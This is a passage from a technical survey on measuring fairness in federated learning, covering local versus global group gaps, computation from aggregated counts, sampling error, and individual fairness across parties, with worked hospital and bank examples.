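|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 0.0359 | 0.0359 | 0.0359 | 0 | 0 |
| Random | Yes | 0.0062 | 0.0062 | 0.0062 | 0 | 0 |
| By sex | No | 0.0014 | 0.0431 | 0 | 0.0431 | 0.0014 |
| By sex | Yes | 0.0110 | 0.0626 | 0 | 0.0626 | 0.0110 |
| By sex and income | No | 0.1761 | 0.0317 | 0 | 0.0317 | 0.1761 |
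| By sex and income | Yes | 0.0935 | 0.0418 | 0.0053 | 0.0365 | 0.0882 |

Under the random division, the penalty reduced both disparities by more than 80%. When the data were divided by sex, it made both worse. Under the third division, it nearly halved the local disparity but increased the global one by about a third. Hamman and Dutta tested only one penalty strength. They also did not report how much the results varied across repeated runs, so the smaller changes may be noise.

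These numbers look tiny because they are in bits. If $r$ is the share of women and $I$ is the global disparity, the demographic parity gap can be as large as $\sqrt{I/2}\,/\,(2r(1-r))$. A third of the people in Adult are women, so a disparity of 0.0359 bits can mean a gap of up to about 0.30.

Another experiment varied the share of women at one party from 10% to 66%. The global disparity stayed between 0.032 and 0.041 bits, so an auditor who saw only that figure would not have noticed that its source changed. The disparity was all unique when both parties had the same share of women, and all redundant at both ends of the range.

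Local disparity also has a weakness, because averaging over the parties can obscure differences between them. In one run it was 0.0536 bits, the average of 0.1056 at one party and 0.0017 at the other. Anyone relying on local disparity also needs each party's number.

### How similar the parties must be

Local gaps say something about the global gap when the parties have similar populations. Wang and colleagues prove that if no local gap exceeds $\alpha$, the global gap is at most $\alpha + \beta$, where $\beta$ is a *heterogeneity coefficient*. For demographic parity,

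$$\beta = \max_k \left| \frac{W_k / M_k}{W / M} - 1 \right| ,$$

where $W_k$ and $M_k$ are the numbers of women and men at party $k$, and $W$ and $M$ are the totals. For equal opportunity, the same formula applies to the people whose true label is positive. The bound does not extend to calibration, because there the relevant group sizes depend on the model's predictions.

The bound works well for nearly identical parties. If the applicants to department A were 52% women and 48% men, and those to department B were the reverse, the coefficient $\beta$ would be 52/48 − 1, or about 0.083. With no local gaps, the global gap could then be at most 0.083. At admission rates of 20% in one department and 80% in the other, it would be 0.024. In the original table, department A has nine women for every man while the college has one, so $\beta$ = 9 − 1 = 8. No gap can exceed 1, so this bound rules nothing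 out. For two departments with mirror-image proportions, the bound stops being informative once two-thirds of one department's applicants are women.

The formula for the global difference gives a tighter limit of $\alpha$ plus the total variation distance between the distributions of women and men over the parties, $\frac{1}{2}\sum_k |q_{1,k} - q_{0,k}|$. This distance is never larger than $\beta$. It is 0.04 for the 52/48 split and 0.8 for the admissions table, where the true gap is 0.48.

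Real parties can differ greatly. *FairFed* (Ezzeldin, Yan and colleagues, 2021) treated the 50 US states and Puerto Rico as 51 parties that jointly predict income, with race (white or non-white) as the sensitive attribute. The white share of the data ranges from 26% in Hawaii to 96% in Vermont. When each state reweighted its own training data to reduce bias, the equal opportunity gap rose slightly, from 0.062 to 0.066, and the demographic parity gap rose from 0.102 to 0.106. The same local correction worked much better on data from three groups of nursing staff at a Los Angeles hospital, where the model predicted stress from wearable sensors and women made up 61% to 82% of each group. It reduced the equal opportunity gap between the sexes from 0.199 to 0.064. Two datasets are too few to establish that the population mix explains the difference, but the results fit the theory.

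### Which question each gap answers

The argument for measuring the gap inside each party is that people encounter the model at one particular party. *Addressing Algorithmic Disparity and Performance Inconsistency in Federated Learning* (Cui, Pan and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a hospital system that predicts which COVID-19 patients will die. Each hospital will use the model on its own patients, and the mix of race and sex differs between hospitals. If the model underestimates the risk to women at one hospital, underestimating the risk to men at another doesn't help those women. Cui and colleagues therefore give each party its own "fairness budget", a limit $\epsilon_k$ on its local gap.

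One shared model may not be the best way to stay within those limits. *pFedFair* (2025) considers parties where features predict outcomes in the same way, so one model would be best for all of them without a fairness requirement. But if women are the majority at one party and men at another, the best model that satisfies local demographic parity differs between them.

Ezzeldin and colleagues argue for the global gap because the goal is a model that does not discriminate against any group in the combined data. The global gap can also be computed when some parties lack the data to measure a local one. A hospital with no female glaucoma patients cannot compute a true positive rate for women, and a phone with one user has no groups to compare. Zhou and Goel dropped a setting that divided COMPAS very unevenly among four parties because some groups at some parties had no people with a particular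 label.

A small party's measured gap can be noisy even when it is defined. Suppose a clinic has 20 women and 20 men with glaucoma, and the model's true positive rate is really 0.8 for both. By chance alone, the clinic will observe an equal opportunity gap of about 0.10 on average. With hundreds of small clinics, some will report large gaps even if the model has none. Pooling the counts removes most of this noise, but it also allows real gaps in opposite directions to cancel.

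A local gap shows whether women fare worse than men at the same hospital, and a global gap shows whether they do across the network. In the example of the old and new clinics, the local gaps are zero, so neither clinic has anything to correct in how it treats the sexes. Women still miss out on more diagnoses across the network because most women with glaucoma go to the clinic with the old cameras. The obvious remedy is to replace those cameras, which is a decision for whoever runs the network.

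Duan and colleagues conclude that a hospital network needs both measurements, because it is legally required to be fair to everyone it serves and must also be fair within each hospital. They set one limit $\epsilon_0$ on the global gap and a separate limit $\epsilon_k$ on each party's gap. *LoGoFair* (2025) also aims for both kinds of fairness, on the grounds that neither implies the other when the parties' data differ. Enforcing both sets of limits can reduce accuracy, but measuring both gaps takes little more work than measuring one, because both are computed from the same group counts.

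### When parties choose different attributes or criteria

All of this assumes the parties agree on a sensitive attribute and a criterion. Zhou and Goel argue that they should not have to agree, because they may serve different populations, fall under different laws and worry about different harms. They propose that the parties first train a shared model with no fairness requirement, and that each party then correct its own copy using whatever attribute and criterion suit it.

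They tested this with four parties on four datasets. One of their corrections randomly changes some of a party's predictions so that error rates match between the groups. On an uneven division of COMPAS, it reduced the average local equalised odds gap from 0.418 to 0.088, while accuracy fell from 67% to 61%. With the method of Ezzeldin and colleagues, the gap was 0.378. These results are evidence that parties can close their local gaps separately, but every party used equalised odds, so the experiments didn't test how well the approach works when the parties' aims differ.

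The averages also hide poor results at individual parties. When Adult was divided unevenly, the correction lowered the average local gap to 0.060, but one party still had a gap of 0.214. On chest X-rays, the method of Ezzeldin and colleagues lowered the average from 0.051 to 0.031 but raised one party's gap from 0.035 to 0.061. Zhou and Goel report local gaps and their weighted average, which is not the global gap, so the effect on women and men across all four parties is unknown.

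Different criteria do not always conflict. Hamman and Dutta suggest that a network could require demographic parity globally and equalised odds locally. Hospitals B and C satisfy both because their differences in base rates cancel. If men had more glaucoma at both hospitals, no useful model with the same error rates at each hospital could satisfy both criteria.

In *Benefits of the Federation?*, Corbucci, Heilmann and Cerrato (2025) examined what happens when parties care about different attributes. They took census data from 20 US states and removed records until ten states had a large demographic parity gap by sex and the other ten by marital status. The states then jointly trained models to predict income, using three methods that each correct for one of the two attributes. For comparison, each state also trained models alone, with and without a correction for its own larger gap.

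A state's gap often grew when joint training corrected for the other attribute, even relative to a model the state had trained alone with no correction. Correcting for marital status, however, usually reduced both gaps more than correcting for sex did, and with one method it helped states with a sex gap more than the states with a marital-status gap that it was meant for. Corbucci and colleagues suspect that this reflects how the two attributes relate in the data, but they did not test the explanation. Joint training reduced the gap for only a limited set of states compared with a corrected model each had trained alone, though more states gained accuracy. The researchers therefore recommend that every party train a fair model on its own data as a baseline before judging the joint one.

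A single fairness figure would be of little use for such a network. An auditor can instead report a gap for each attribute at each party, and a global gap for each attribute that all the parties record. A state with a sex gap could then see whether a model that corrects for marital status has helped or harmed it.

Corbucci and colleagues also tried grouping the states by aim and training a separate model for each group. This reduced the gaps for both attributes, including the one that the group was not trying to correct, but slightly lowered accuracy. It also gives the server more work, because it has to combine several models. Before the groups can be formed, each party has to find out which people its own data disadvantage and disclose this to the other parties or to the server.

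## Computing group gaps from each party's counts

Hospitals can compute any of the gaps described so far without sharing patient records, because each hospital can count its own patients and a global gap depends only on the totals. The harder part is deciding how much to trust the result when some counts are small, a hospital drops out, or two hospitals record the same thing differently.

### Count first, divide last

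1. The hospitals fix one version of the model, one threshold for flagging a patient, and a set of test patients whom none of them used in training.
2. Each hospital runs the model on its test patients and sorts them into four cells: women with glaucoma, women without it, men with glaucoma and men without it. For each cell it counts the patients and how many of them the model flagged, which makes eight numbers.
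3. The hospitals add up each of the eight numbers by secure aggregation.
4. The server divides the totals to get each group's rates, then subtracts.

Let $N_{a,y,k}$ be the number of test patients at hospital $k$ in group $a$ with true label $y$, and $F_{a,y,k}$ the number of those whom the model flagged. The global true positive rate of group $a$ is

$$\text{TPR}_a = \frac{\sum_k F_{a,1,k}}{\sum_k N_{a,1,k}} .$$

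Setting $y = 0$ gives the false positive rate, and combining both labels gives the selection rate. The same totals give each group's base rate, and comparing these rates across groups shows whether demographic parity and equalised odds can both hold.

*Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning with Verifiable Fairness Guarantees* (2026) lists sums by group and prediction only. These are enough for demographic parity, but equalised odds, which the paper also defines, needs counts by true label as well. For models that choose among several diagnoses, *FedFACT* (2025) uses a table of true against predicted outcomes for each group at each party, or 18 numbers per party with two groups and three diagnoses. The entries are shares of a group at one party, so each party would have to convert them back into counts before they are added across parties.

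Division comes last because the privacy tools support addition but not division. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) uses additive homomorphic encryption, which lets a server add numbers without decrypting them, so it has to break each metric into simpler operations.

Hospitals that run the joint model on their own machines should also agree on its numerical format, because the format can change the model's decisions. Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, ran the same models on the same records with different hardware and numerical precision. Strict 32-bit arithmetic on three different processors changed none of one language model's 204,204 decisions. But when a larger language model was run in a compressed 8-bit format in a test of predicting employment, it selected 54% of people instead of 45%, and its demographic parity gap between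 the sexes fell from 0.057 to 0.042, below the paper's limit of 0.05. This doesn't mean the compressed model was fairer, because its gap exceeded the limit when it selected as many people as the original.

Unless the hospitals turn a rule such as "flag the riskiest 10%" into one shared numerical cut-off, each will flag 10% of its own patients, and a hospital with sicker patients will use a higher cut-off.

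### Three hospitals and an undefined gap

Suppose the three hospitals count how many of their test patients with glaucoma the model flags.

| | Women: flagged / ill | Men: flagged / ill | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 1 | 40 / 80 (50%) | 12 / 20 (60%) | 10 points |
| Hospital 2 | 9 / 10 (90%) | 81 / 90 (90%) | 0 |
| Hospital 3 | 7 / 10 (70%) | 0 / 0 | Undefined |
| All | 56 / 100 (56%) | 93 / 110 (84.5%) | 28.5 points |

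The model finds 84.5% of the men with glaucoma but only 56% of the women, a global gap of 28.5 percentage points. The two defined local gaps average 5 points. Most of the global gap arises because 80 of the 100 women attend hospital 1, where the model works badly for both sexes, while 90 of the 110 men attend hospital 2, where it works well.

Hospital 3's local gap is undefined because the hospital has no men with glaucoma, which makes the rate for men zero divided by zero. Hundreds of healthy men would not change this. Leaving the hospital out of an average ignores its ten women, and entering a gap of zero would report fairness that nobody has measured.

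Ezzeldin and colleagues use each party's local gap to set its weight in FairFed training, so they need a value for every party. When a party's gap is undefined, they substitute the difference between its accuracy and the overall accuracy. Training can then continue, but the substitute does not compare women with men.

Even when a party's gap is defined, it can be almost useless. In one artificial division of COMPAS, a party has 3,286 people from one racial group and one person from the other, so the second group's selection rate there can only be 0% or 100%. Adding up the parties' counts before computing the gap avoids both problems, because that one person counts only once and hospital 3's women are counted like any others.

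### FairFed's formula: one number from each party

FairFed computes the same global gap in a different way. The hospitals use secure aggregation once, before training, to find the total numbers of women and men with glaucoma, $N_{0,1}$ and $N_{1,1}$. The server sends these totals to every hospital, and hospital $k$ then calculates one component:

$$m_k = \frac{F_{0,1,k}}{N_{0,1}} - \frac{F_{1,1,k}}{N_{1,1}} .$$

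Ezzeldin and colleagues write this with probabilities, but it simplifies to these counts. A second secure sum of the components gives $\text{TPR}_0 - \text{TPR}_1$. In the example:

- hospital 1: 40/100 − 12/110 = 0.291
- hospital 2: 9/100 − 81/110 = −0.646
- hospital 3: 7/100 − 0/110 = 0.070

The sum is −0.285, which is the same gap with a negative sign because women do worse. The components differ from the local gaps. Hospital 1's component is positive even though its women do worse than its men. Hospital 2 has the largest component but a local gap of zero, and hospital 3 has a component even though its local gap is undefined.

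After the first sum, each new version of the model needs only one number from each hospital. This suits FairFed, which measures the gap in every round of training. For demographic parity, the same formula applies to all patients instead of only those with glaucoma. The paper's formula for demographic parity has a misprint. One term uses the share of a party's people who have a positive label, but it should use the share who belong to group 1.

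Wang and colleagues derive the same components for the wider class of metrics of the form $|a/b - c/d|$, where each letter is a quantity that adds up across parties. Every party divides by the network's totals instead of its own, so the components add up to the global gap, whereas no fixed set of weights can turn local gaps into the global one.

This shortcut does not work for calibration. To compare how reliable a flag is for each sex, the hospitals divide the number of correctly flagged women by all flagged women, and do the same for men. The number of women with glaucoma stays at 100 throughout training, but the number of flagged women may be 80 in one round and 95 in the next. The hospitals must therefore add up the denominators again whenever the model changes. For a finished model, they do not need any extra sums, because the eight totals already include everyone the model flagged.

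### How precise the gap is

The test patients are a sample, and another sample would give a different gap. For an equal opportunity gap, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{TPR}_0 (1 - \text{TPR}_0)}{N_{0,1}} + \frac{\text{TPR}_1 (1 - \text{TPR}_1)}{N_{1,1}}} .$$

This formula needs only the eight totals. For the network, the standard error is 6 points, and a 95% confidence interval (1.96 standard errors on each side) runs from 17 to 40 points. For hospital 1, the standard error is 12 points and the interval runs from −14 to 34, so the data are compatible with the model working better for women there. Hospital 2's gap is zero, with a standard error of 10 points, but it would have been 10 points if the model had missed one more woman.

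FairFed's sum does not include the separate rates, so the server cannot calculate the standard error from it. The server can only use the group totals to calculate an upper bound of 7 points on the standard error.

Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) prove in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* that intervals of this kind are valid for large samples. The formula fails for small ones. If a model flags all ten women with glaucoma at a clinic, the formula gives that rate a standard error of zero, even though ten patients are too few to determine the rate exactly.

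They therefore switch to a Bayesian method when any cell has fewer than 30 people. The method starts by treating all rates as equally likely, then uses the counts to update their probabilities. It then draws many pairs of rates and reports the range of the middle 95% of the resulting gaps. For the ten women, it puts the true rate between about 72% and nearly 100%. The rule also applies to the network in the example because the model missed only 17 men, but the Bayesian interval is almost the same, at about 16 to 40 points.

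A simpler safeguard is a minimum group size. If the minimum were 30 women and 30 men with glaucoma, for example, no hospital could report an equal opportunity gap alone, but the network could. The hospitals should apply the minimum after adding their counts. If each hospital withheld its own cells of fewer than 30 patients, the sum would include only hospital 1's women and hospital 2's men, and the gap would appear to be 40 points.

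An interval can also help the parties decide what to do about a gap. In *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?*, Fan and Wang (2026) recommend correcting the model, monitoring it, collecting more data or doing nothing, based on the size of the gap, the probability that it exceeds a chosen threshold, the width of the interval and the number of positive cases. In their simulations, this reduced the average penalty for wrong decisions by 19.2% compared with acting on the gap alone, though the reduction depends on the penalties they assigned to each mistake. By this reasoning, hospital 1 should probably test more men before changing anything, while the network already has good evidence of a problem.

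### Groups that overlap

Sampling error becomes much worse when an auditor combines attributes, for example to compare Black women with white men. *Toward Fair Federated Learning under Demographic Disparities and Data Imbalance* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) divided 45,222 records from Adult among five parties and listed ten groups by race and sex. The smallest group, women of "other" race, made up 0.3% of each party's data, or about 27 people. Each party set aside 20% of its data for testing, which would leave about five of these women. The five test sets together would include about 27, of whom perhaps two had a positive label. Adding up the parties' counts helps, but two people are too few for a usable true positive rate.

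The same problem occurs in their clinical data, which cover patients resuscitated after cardiac arrest. Hispanic women made up 0.9% of one party's patients, and none of them had a good neurological outcome. The group's true positive rate at that party is therefore undefined, whatever the model predicts.

Ferrara and colleagues calculate how large a group must be before a test can detect that a model disadvantages it. If the model gives half of all people a negative prediction, the test can detect disadvantage in a group of ten only when at least nine members receive one. If the model gives 90% of people a negative prediction, the group needs at least 35 members, and in a group of exactly 35, every member must receive one. This matters for disease detection, where models give most people a negative prediction.

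They also compared their test with a fixed limit of 0.1 on the demographic parity gap, using 20 random training-test splits of COMPAS. For one small group, the gap exceeded the limit in roughly half the splits, while the result of their test was the same in all 20. However, testing more groups makes at least one false alarm more likely. If a model treats ten groups fairly and an auditor tests each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40% when the tests are independent.

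### Why many local limits can be impossible to meet

Suppose every hospital requires its own measured gap to stay within a limit $\epsilon$. In *FedFair* (a different method from FairFed), Chu, Wang and colleagues (2021) show why this can fail. They assume that all parties draw their data from the same distribution, so the local gaps all estimate the same true gap and differ only by chance. They measure the gap in the model's average error, or loss, because a training algorithm can adjust this smoothly.

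Even if a model has no true gap, one hospital may by chance measure a gap of +15 points and another a gap of −15. If both limit the gap to 10 points in either direction, the first needs a change to the model that lowers its measured gap by at least 5 points, and the second needs one that raises its gap by at least 5. A change that moves both measurements by about the same amount cannot satisfy both hospitals. Such conflicts become likely with dozens of small hospitals.

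Chu and colleagues instead limit the average of the local gaps, which is zero in this example. If $\sigma^2_{\text{avg}}$ is the average variance of the local gaps, the average of $N$ independent gaps has variance

$$\sigma^2_{\text{fed}} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{avg}}}{N} .$$

With 50 parties and a standard error of 10 points at each, the average has a standard error of 1.4 points. Averaging works best when the parties are of similar size. If a large hospital has a standard error of 2 points and a small clinic has one of 20, their average has a standard error of 10, five times the hospital's own.

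They also prove a better fairness guarantee for the limit on the average than for separate local limits. But any model that meets every local limit also meets the limit on the average, so it gets the better guarantee too. The main disadvantage of local limits is that there may be no model that meets them all.

Their experiments support this. They divided Adult at random among 50 parties, COMPAS among 20, and a drug use survey among 10. As they tightened the local limits, these quickly became impossible to meet. On COMPAS, the best logistic regression model with local limits had an equal opportunity gap of 0.21 and an accuracy of 69%, compared with 0.05 and 67% for a limit on the average.

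Limiting the average local gap reliably limits the global gap only if the parties' data have identical distributions. In the three-hospital example, the average local gap is 5 points, so a model with a global gap of 28.5 points would pass a limit of 10 on the average. A limit on the global gap, computed from summed counts, does not need this assumption and, like a limit on the average, avoids conflicting local requirements.

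### Missing hospitals and inconsistent records

*Information Theoretic Secure Aggregation with User Dropouts* (2021) describes how secure aggregation can still recover the remaining parties' sum when others drop out. But that sum covers a different population. If hospital 2 drops out, the model finds 47 of 90 women and 12 of 20 men, and the gap falls from 28.5 points to 7.8. An auditor should therefore report which hospitals a gap covers.

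Each hospital should also send its eight numbers in a single message, so that the numerator and denominator always cover the same patients. FairFed's components can fail to do this because they use totals from before training. If hospital 3 drops out, the correct gap for the other two is 30.1 points, but their components add up to 35.5.

In experiments by Chu and colleagues, dropping up to half the parties in each round barely affected logistic regression models trained with a limit on the average. This result is less reassuring for hospitals, because the researchers divided the data at random, so any half of the parties resembled the rest.

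Parties may also code groups differently. Of the two datasets Wu and colleagues used, Adult has the racial categories "Native American" and "other" but not "Hispanic", while the cardiac arrest data have "Hispanic" but not "Native American" or "other". If two hospitals used these schemes, a Hispanic woman would be counted as Hispanic at one and under a different category at the other. US mortgage records, which Zhang and Chu used, have a "joint" category for applications whose two applicants belong to different groups. A bank that recorded only the main applicant would put the same application in another category. The parties need to agree on shared categories before they count, even if each keeps finer ones for its own use.

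Different definitions of the disease can change the result even more. Suppose hospital 1 counted suspected as well as confirmed cases of glaucoma, while the others counted only confirmed ones. Of its 80 women, 40 are confirmed cases, and the model flagged 36 of those. Of its 20 men, 10 are confirmed cases, and the model flagged nine. If hospital 1 counts only confirmed cases, the network's detection rates are 52 of 60 women (86.7%) and 90 of 100 men (90%), and the gap is 3.3 points instead of 28.5. Secure aggregation makes such a mistake harder to find, because nobody sees hospital 1's unusually low detection rates next to the others'.

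### What the server learns

The schemes differ in how much they reveal about each hospital.

| What each hospital sends | What the server learns about that hospital | What it learns about the network |
|---|---|---|
| Its eight counts, openly | Its group sizes, disease rates and error rates | All rates and gaps |
| Its local gap, openly (Chu and colleagues) | The size and direction of its gap | The average local gap |
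| Its eight counts, by secure aggregation | Only what the totals imply | All rates and global gaps |
| Its FairFed component, by secure aggregation | Only what the totals imply | Group totals and the global gap, but not each group's rate |

Ezzeldin and colleagues point out that several earlier methods require each party to openly report the model's performance on every group. A local gap reveals something about a party's patients, although Chu and colleagues say that sending it reveals nothing about the distribution of the party's data. Their method could hide the local gaps by secure aggregation, since it uses only their sum. *Fairis* (2026), in which parties also send fairness scores openly, acknowledges that the scores reveal which parties are more biased than others, though not their group statistics.

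FairFed's component reveals the least about the network, which can be a drawback. The server obtains the 28.5-point gap but not the two rates, which could be 56% and 84.5% or 10% and 38.5%. A regulator who wants the ratio of the rates, or the number of women the model misses, needs the eight totals. But exact totals for small groups can expose individual patients.

Secure aggregation can also fail if the server lies about who has dropped out. The survey *SoK* (2026) explains that a server could falsely report that hospital 3 had dropped out, ask the other hospitals to help reconstruct its mask, and use the mask to read its counts. To prevent this, each hospital adds a second mask, and the others help the server reconstruct only one of the two. If hospital 3 really has dropped out, the server needs only the mask that hospital 3 shared with the others. If hospital 3's message has arrived and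 the server lies to get that mask, the second mask still hides the counts.

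## Individual fairness when similar people are held by different parties

Every gap described so far is a difference between group averages, so a model can pass all of these tests and still treat two nearly identical patients differently. Two women of the same age, with the same eye pressure and very similar retinal images, might go to different hospitals, and the model might flag only one of the women. *Individual fairness* requires that people who are similar for the task receive similar predictions. To check it, an auditor has to compare individuals with each other, and in a federation different parties often hold their records.

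### The condition on every pair

Dwork and colleagues wrote the requirement as an inequality. Let $M(x)$ be the probabilities that a model assigns to the possible outcomes for person $x$, let $D$ measure how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and let $d(x, y)$ be the *task distance*, which says how different two people are in the respects that matter for this decision. Then

$$D(M(x), M(y)) \le d(x, y) \quad \text{for every pair } x, y.$$

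For a yes-or-no decision, $D$ can be the difference between the two people's chances of a yes. Fleisher, in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, gives the example of two college applicants from the same school with similar grades and test scores, one of whom has a less wealthy family. If wealth should not matter, their task distance is tiny, say 0.01. A model that gives them chances of 0.9 and 0.7 violates the condition, because the difference of 0.2 is more than 0.01.

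The condition applies to probabilities, and a hard threshold turns every probability into 0 or 1. If two patients fall just above and just below the threshold, their probabilities then differ by 1, however similar the patients are. A hospital's risk scores can therefore satisfy the condition while its flags violate it, so an auditor should say which they tested. Fleisher notes that a strict version of the principle would also forbid a minimum driving age.

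Many models can satisfy the condition, including one that treats everybody identically. Dwork and colleagues choose among them with a loss function, which assigns a penalty to each outcome for each person. They show that linear programming can find the model with the lowest expected loss that meets the condition for every pair.

### Three measurements

The most direct measurement looks for violations. An auditor can count the pairs that break the condition or report the worst ratio,

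$$\max_{i \ne j} \frac{|f(x_i) - f(x_j)|}{d(x_i, x_j)},$$

where $f(x)$ is the model's score and anything above 1 is a violation. With 10,000 patients there are almost 50 million pairs. Arcolezi, Alishahi and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Play for Individuals, Foul Play for Groups?*, save time by comparing each person only with the 100 nearest others.

Neither number says how much the scores would have to change. Shah (2026), in *Elicited Adaptation*, supplies a formula for that. If $d$ is a proper distance, the smallest change that repairs every violation moves no score by more than

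$$r = \frac{1}{2} \max_{i,j} \big[\, |f(x_i) - f(x_j)| - d(x_i, x_j) \,\big]_+ ,$$

where the brackets replace negative values with zero. For the two college applicants, $r$ is (0.2 − 0.01)/2 = 0.095, which would bring their chances to 0.805 and 0.795.

The *consistency score* compares each person's prediction with the average prediction of that person's $k$ nearest neighbours, $N_k(i)$:

$$C = 1 - \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| \hat{y}_i - \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j \in N_k(i)} \hat{y}_j \right| .$$

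If the model flags a patient and four of her five nearest neighbours, she contributes a difference of 0.2. A score of 1 means everyone's prediction matches their neighbours'. Some papers leave out the subtraction from 1, so lower scores are better.

The score depends heavily on the share of people the model selects. A lottery that picks a share $p$ of people at random has an expected score of $1 - 2p(1-p)$, which is 0.905 for $p$ = 5%, so even random selection can appear to score well. Consistency scores are therefore only comparable between models with similar selection rates.

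The *flip rate* compares each person with a hypothetical version of the same person. If $x_i^{\text{cf}}$ is person $i$ with the sensitive attribute changed, then

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big[\hat{y}(x_i) \ne \hat{y}(x_i^{\text{cf}})\big] .$$

If the model does not take sex as an input, changing only the sex field cannot change any prediction, so the flip rate is always zero. A meaningful test must also change the features that sex affects, and someone has to decide which those are.

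In a horizontal split with one shared model, the flip rate is the easiest of the three to compute. Each hospital counts its own flips, and the hospitals add the counts by secure aggregation. The other two measurements need pairs of real people, and different hospitals may hold the records of the two people in a pair.

### Links to demographic parity and differential privacy

A model can treat similar people similarly and still violate demographic parity. Dwork and colleagues showed that, if no two people are more than 1 apart, the largest demographic parity gap such a model can have between two groups equals the *earthmover distance* between them. This is the smallest average distance that members of one group would have to move for their distribution to match the other group's.

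Suppose the task distance between two patients is the difference in their estimated risk. Half the women have a risk of 0.2 and half 0.4, while half the men have a risk of 0.4 and half 0.6. Raising every woman's risk by 0.2 makes the two distributions match, so the earthmover distance between them is 0.2. A model that flags each patient with a probability equal to their risk satisfies the condition and has a gap of 0.2. If the two distributions were the same, every model that met the condition would satisfy demographic parity.

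When the groups are far apart, the individual fairness condition can conflict sharply with demographic parity. In one of Dwork and colleagues' examples, nine-tenths of a minority and one-tenth of the majority have low credit scores. The condition lets a lender show a better offer to people with high scores, so few of the minority see it. If the lender must also satisfy demographic parity, it has to show nearly the same mix of offers to everyone. As a compromise, they suggest requiring parity, keeping the condition for pairs within each group, and relaxing it for pairs from different groups.

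Differential privacy has the same mathematical form, with whole databases in place of people. Let $D_\infty$ be the largest absolute logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same outcome. A computation $M$ satisfies differential privacy with budget $\varepsilon$ (and $\delta = 0$) exactly when

$$D_\infty(M(x), M(y)) \le \varepsilon \cdot |x \,\triangle\, y| ,$$

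where $|x \,\triangle\, y|$ is the number of records that are in one database and not the other. For databases that differ in one record, this limits the ratio of probabilities to $e^\varepsilon$, as in the usual definition.

Differential privacy and individual fairness share a mathematical form, but one cannot substitute for the other. Differentially private training limits how much a model depends on any one patient's training record, but the finished model can still treat two similar patients very differently.

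### Four applicants at two banks

Suppose two banks have two loan applicants each. The only relevant feature is the share of income that goes to existing debts, and the task distance between two applicants is the difference in that share. Each bank has adapted the joint model to its own customers. Bank 1 refuses both its applicants, and bank 2 accepts both its applicants.

| Debt share | Bank | Decision | Nearest at the same bank | Nearest at either bank |
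|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1 | Refused | 0.20, refused | 0.15, accepted |
| 0.15 | 2 | Accepted | 0.25, accepted | 0.10 or 0.20, both refused |
| 0.20 | 1 | Refused | 0.10, refused | 0.15 or 0.25, both accepted |
| 0.25 | 2 | Accepted | 0.15, accepted | 0.20, refused |

With one neighbour per person, each bank has a perfect consistency score of 1, so any average of the two scores is also 1. The score on the pooled data is 0, because every applicant's nearest neighbour is at the other bank and got the opposite decision. The applicant with the least debt was refused, and the one with the most was accepted.

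The pairs show the same pattern. Both pairs within a bank satisfy the condition, and all four pairs across the banks violate it. By Shah's formula, repairing the violations would change the chances of acceptance by at least 0.475. The smallest such change would make them 0.475 at bank 1 and 0.525 at bank 2, close to a coin toss for everyone.

Local scores can also be too low. If one bank has applicants at 0.10 and 0.90, and the other has applicants at 0.12 and 0.88, a model that accepts the low values and refuses the high ones gets a local score of 0 at both banks, because each applicant's nearest neighbour at the same bank is not similar, but a pooled score of 1.

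The share of pairs of people that parties can check on their own falls as the number of parties grows. With $K$ parties of equal size, only about one pair in $K$ falls within a single party, so 50 hospitals checking their own patients would together examine about 2% of the pairs, and phones with one user each would examine none.

### One shared model or many adapted ones

The banks' problem arises because they use different decision rules. If all parties use the same model with the same threshold, anyone who has a copy can test it on any two profiles, including invented ones. For some models, a formula also limits how much two people's scores can differ. In logistic regression with weights $w$, the difference is at most $\|w\|/4$ times the Euclidean distance between their features. If $\|w\| = 2$, two patients whose features are 0.1 apart have scores that differ by at most 0.05, whichever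 hospitals they attend.

The real records are still needed to tell whether a violation affects anyone, because a model's output might change abruptly in a region where there are no patients. The consistency score also requires real neighbours, even for a shared model.

Adapted models should also be checked for whether any two parties' models give the same score to the same profile. The condition requires this because the task distance between identical people is zero. Separate corrections at each party, of the kind Zhou and Goel propose for group gaps, will generally violate this requirement, and so will separate thresholds. A difference between the parties may justify different scores, for instance if one hospital has an older camera, but that argument is harder to make for a bank's branch network. Parties that rely on such a difference should write it into the task distance, where others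 can dispute it.

The parties can do much of this check without comparing patients. Suppose each local model's scores change by at most $L$ times the task distance, and two models never differ by more than $\Delta$ on the same profile. Then for patient $x$ at hospital 1 and patient $y$ at hospital 2,

$$|f_1(x) - f_2(y)| \le L \cdot d(x, y) + \Delta .$$

An auditor who has both models can estimate $\Delta$ by running them on the same invented profiles. For the two banks, $\Delta$ would be 1 on the profiles in the table if one bank refused everyone in that range and the other accepted everyone. Finding real neighbours across parties requires additional techniques, such as computing the distances on secret-shared data.

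Shah describes the same limitation in a setting where several communities each set a fairness standard for comparisons among their own members. A model can meet all of these standards while giving everyone in one community a score of 0 and everyone in another a score of 1. Preventing this requires comparing people across communities, and someone has to decide what those comparisons should protect.

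### Who decides which people are similar

Dwork and colleagues expected a regulator or a civil rights organisation to propose the task distance, and wanted it to be public and open to revision. They also called justifying access to such a distance one of the most challenging parts of their framework. Fleisher illustrates part of the difficulty with two example universities. One gives Black applicants a lower chance of admission because its racist environment makes them less likely to succeed there. The other treats a Black applicant with a test score of 1250 as similar to a white applicant with 1400, to allow for bias in the test and unequal access to preparation. Each university can construct a task distance under which its model satisfies the condition, so distinguishing between them requires a moral judgement made beforehand.

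Recent work tries to learn the distance from people's answers to simple questions. A common choice is a *Mahalanobis distance*,

$$d(x, y) = \sqrt{(x - y)^\top W (x - y)} ,$$

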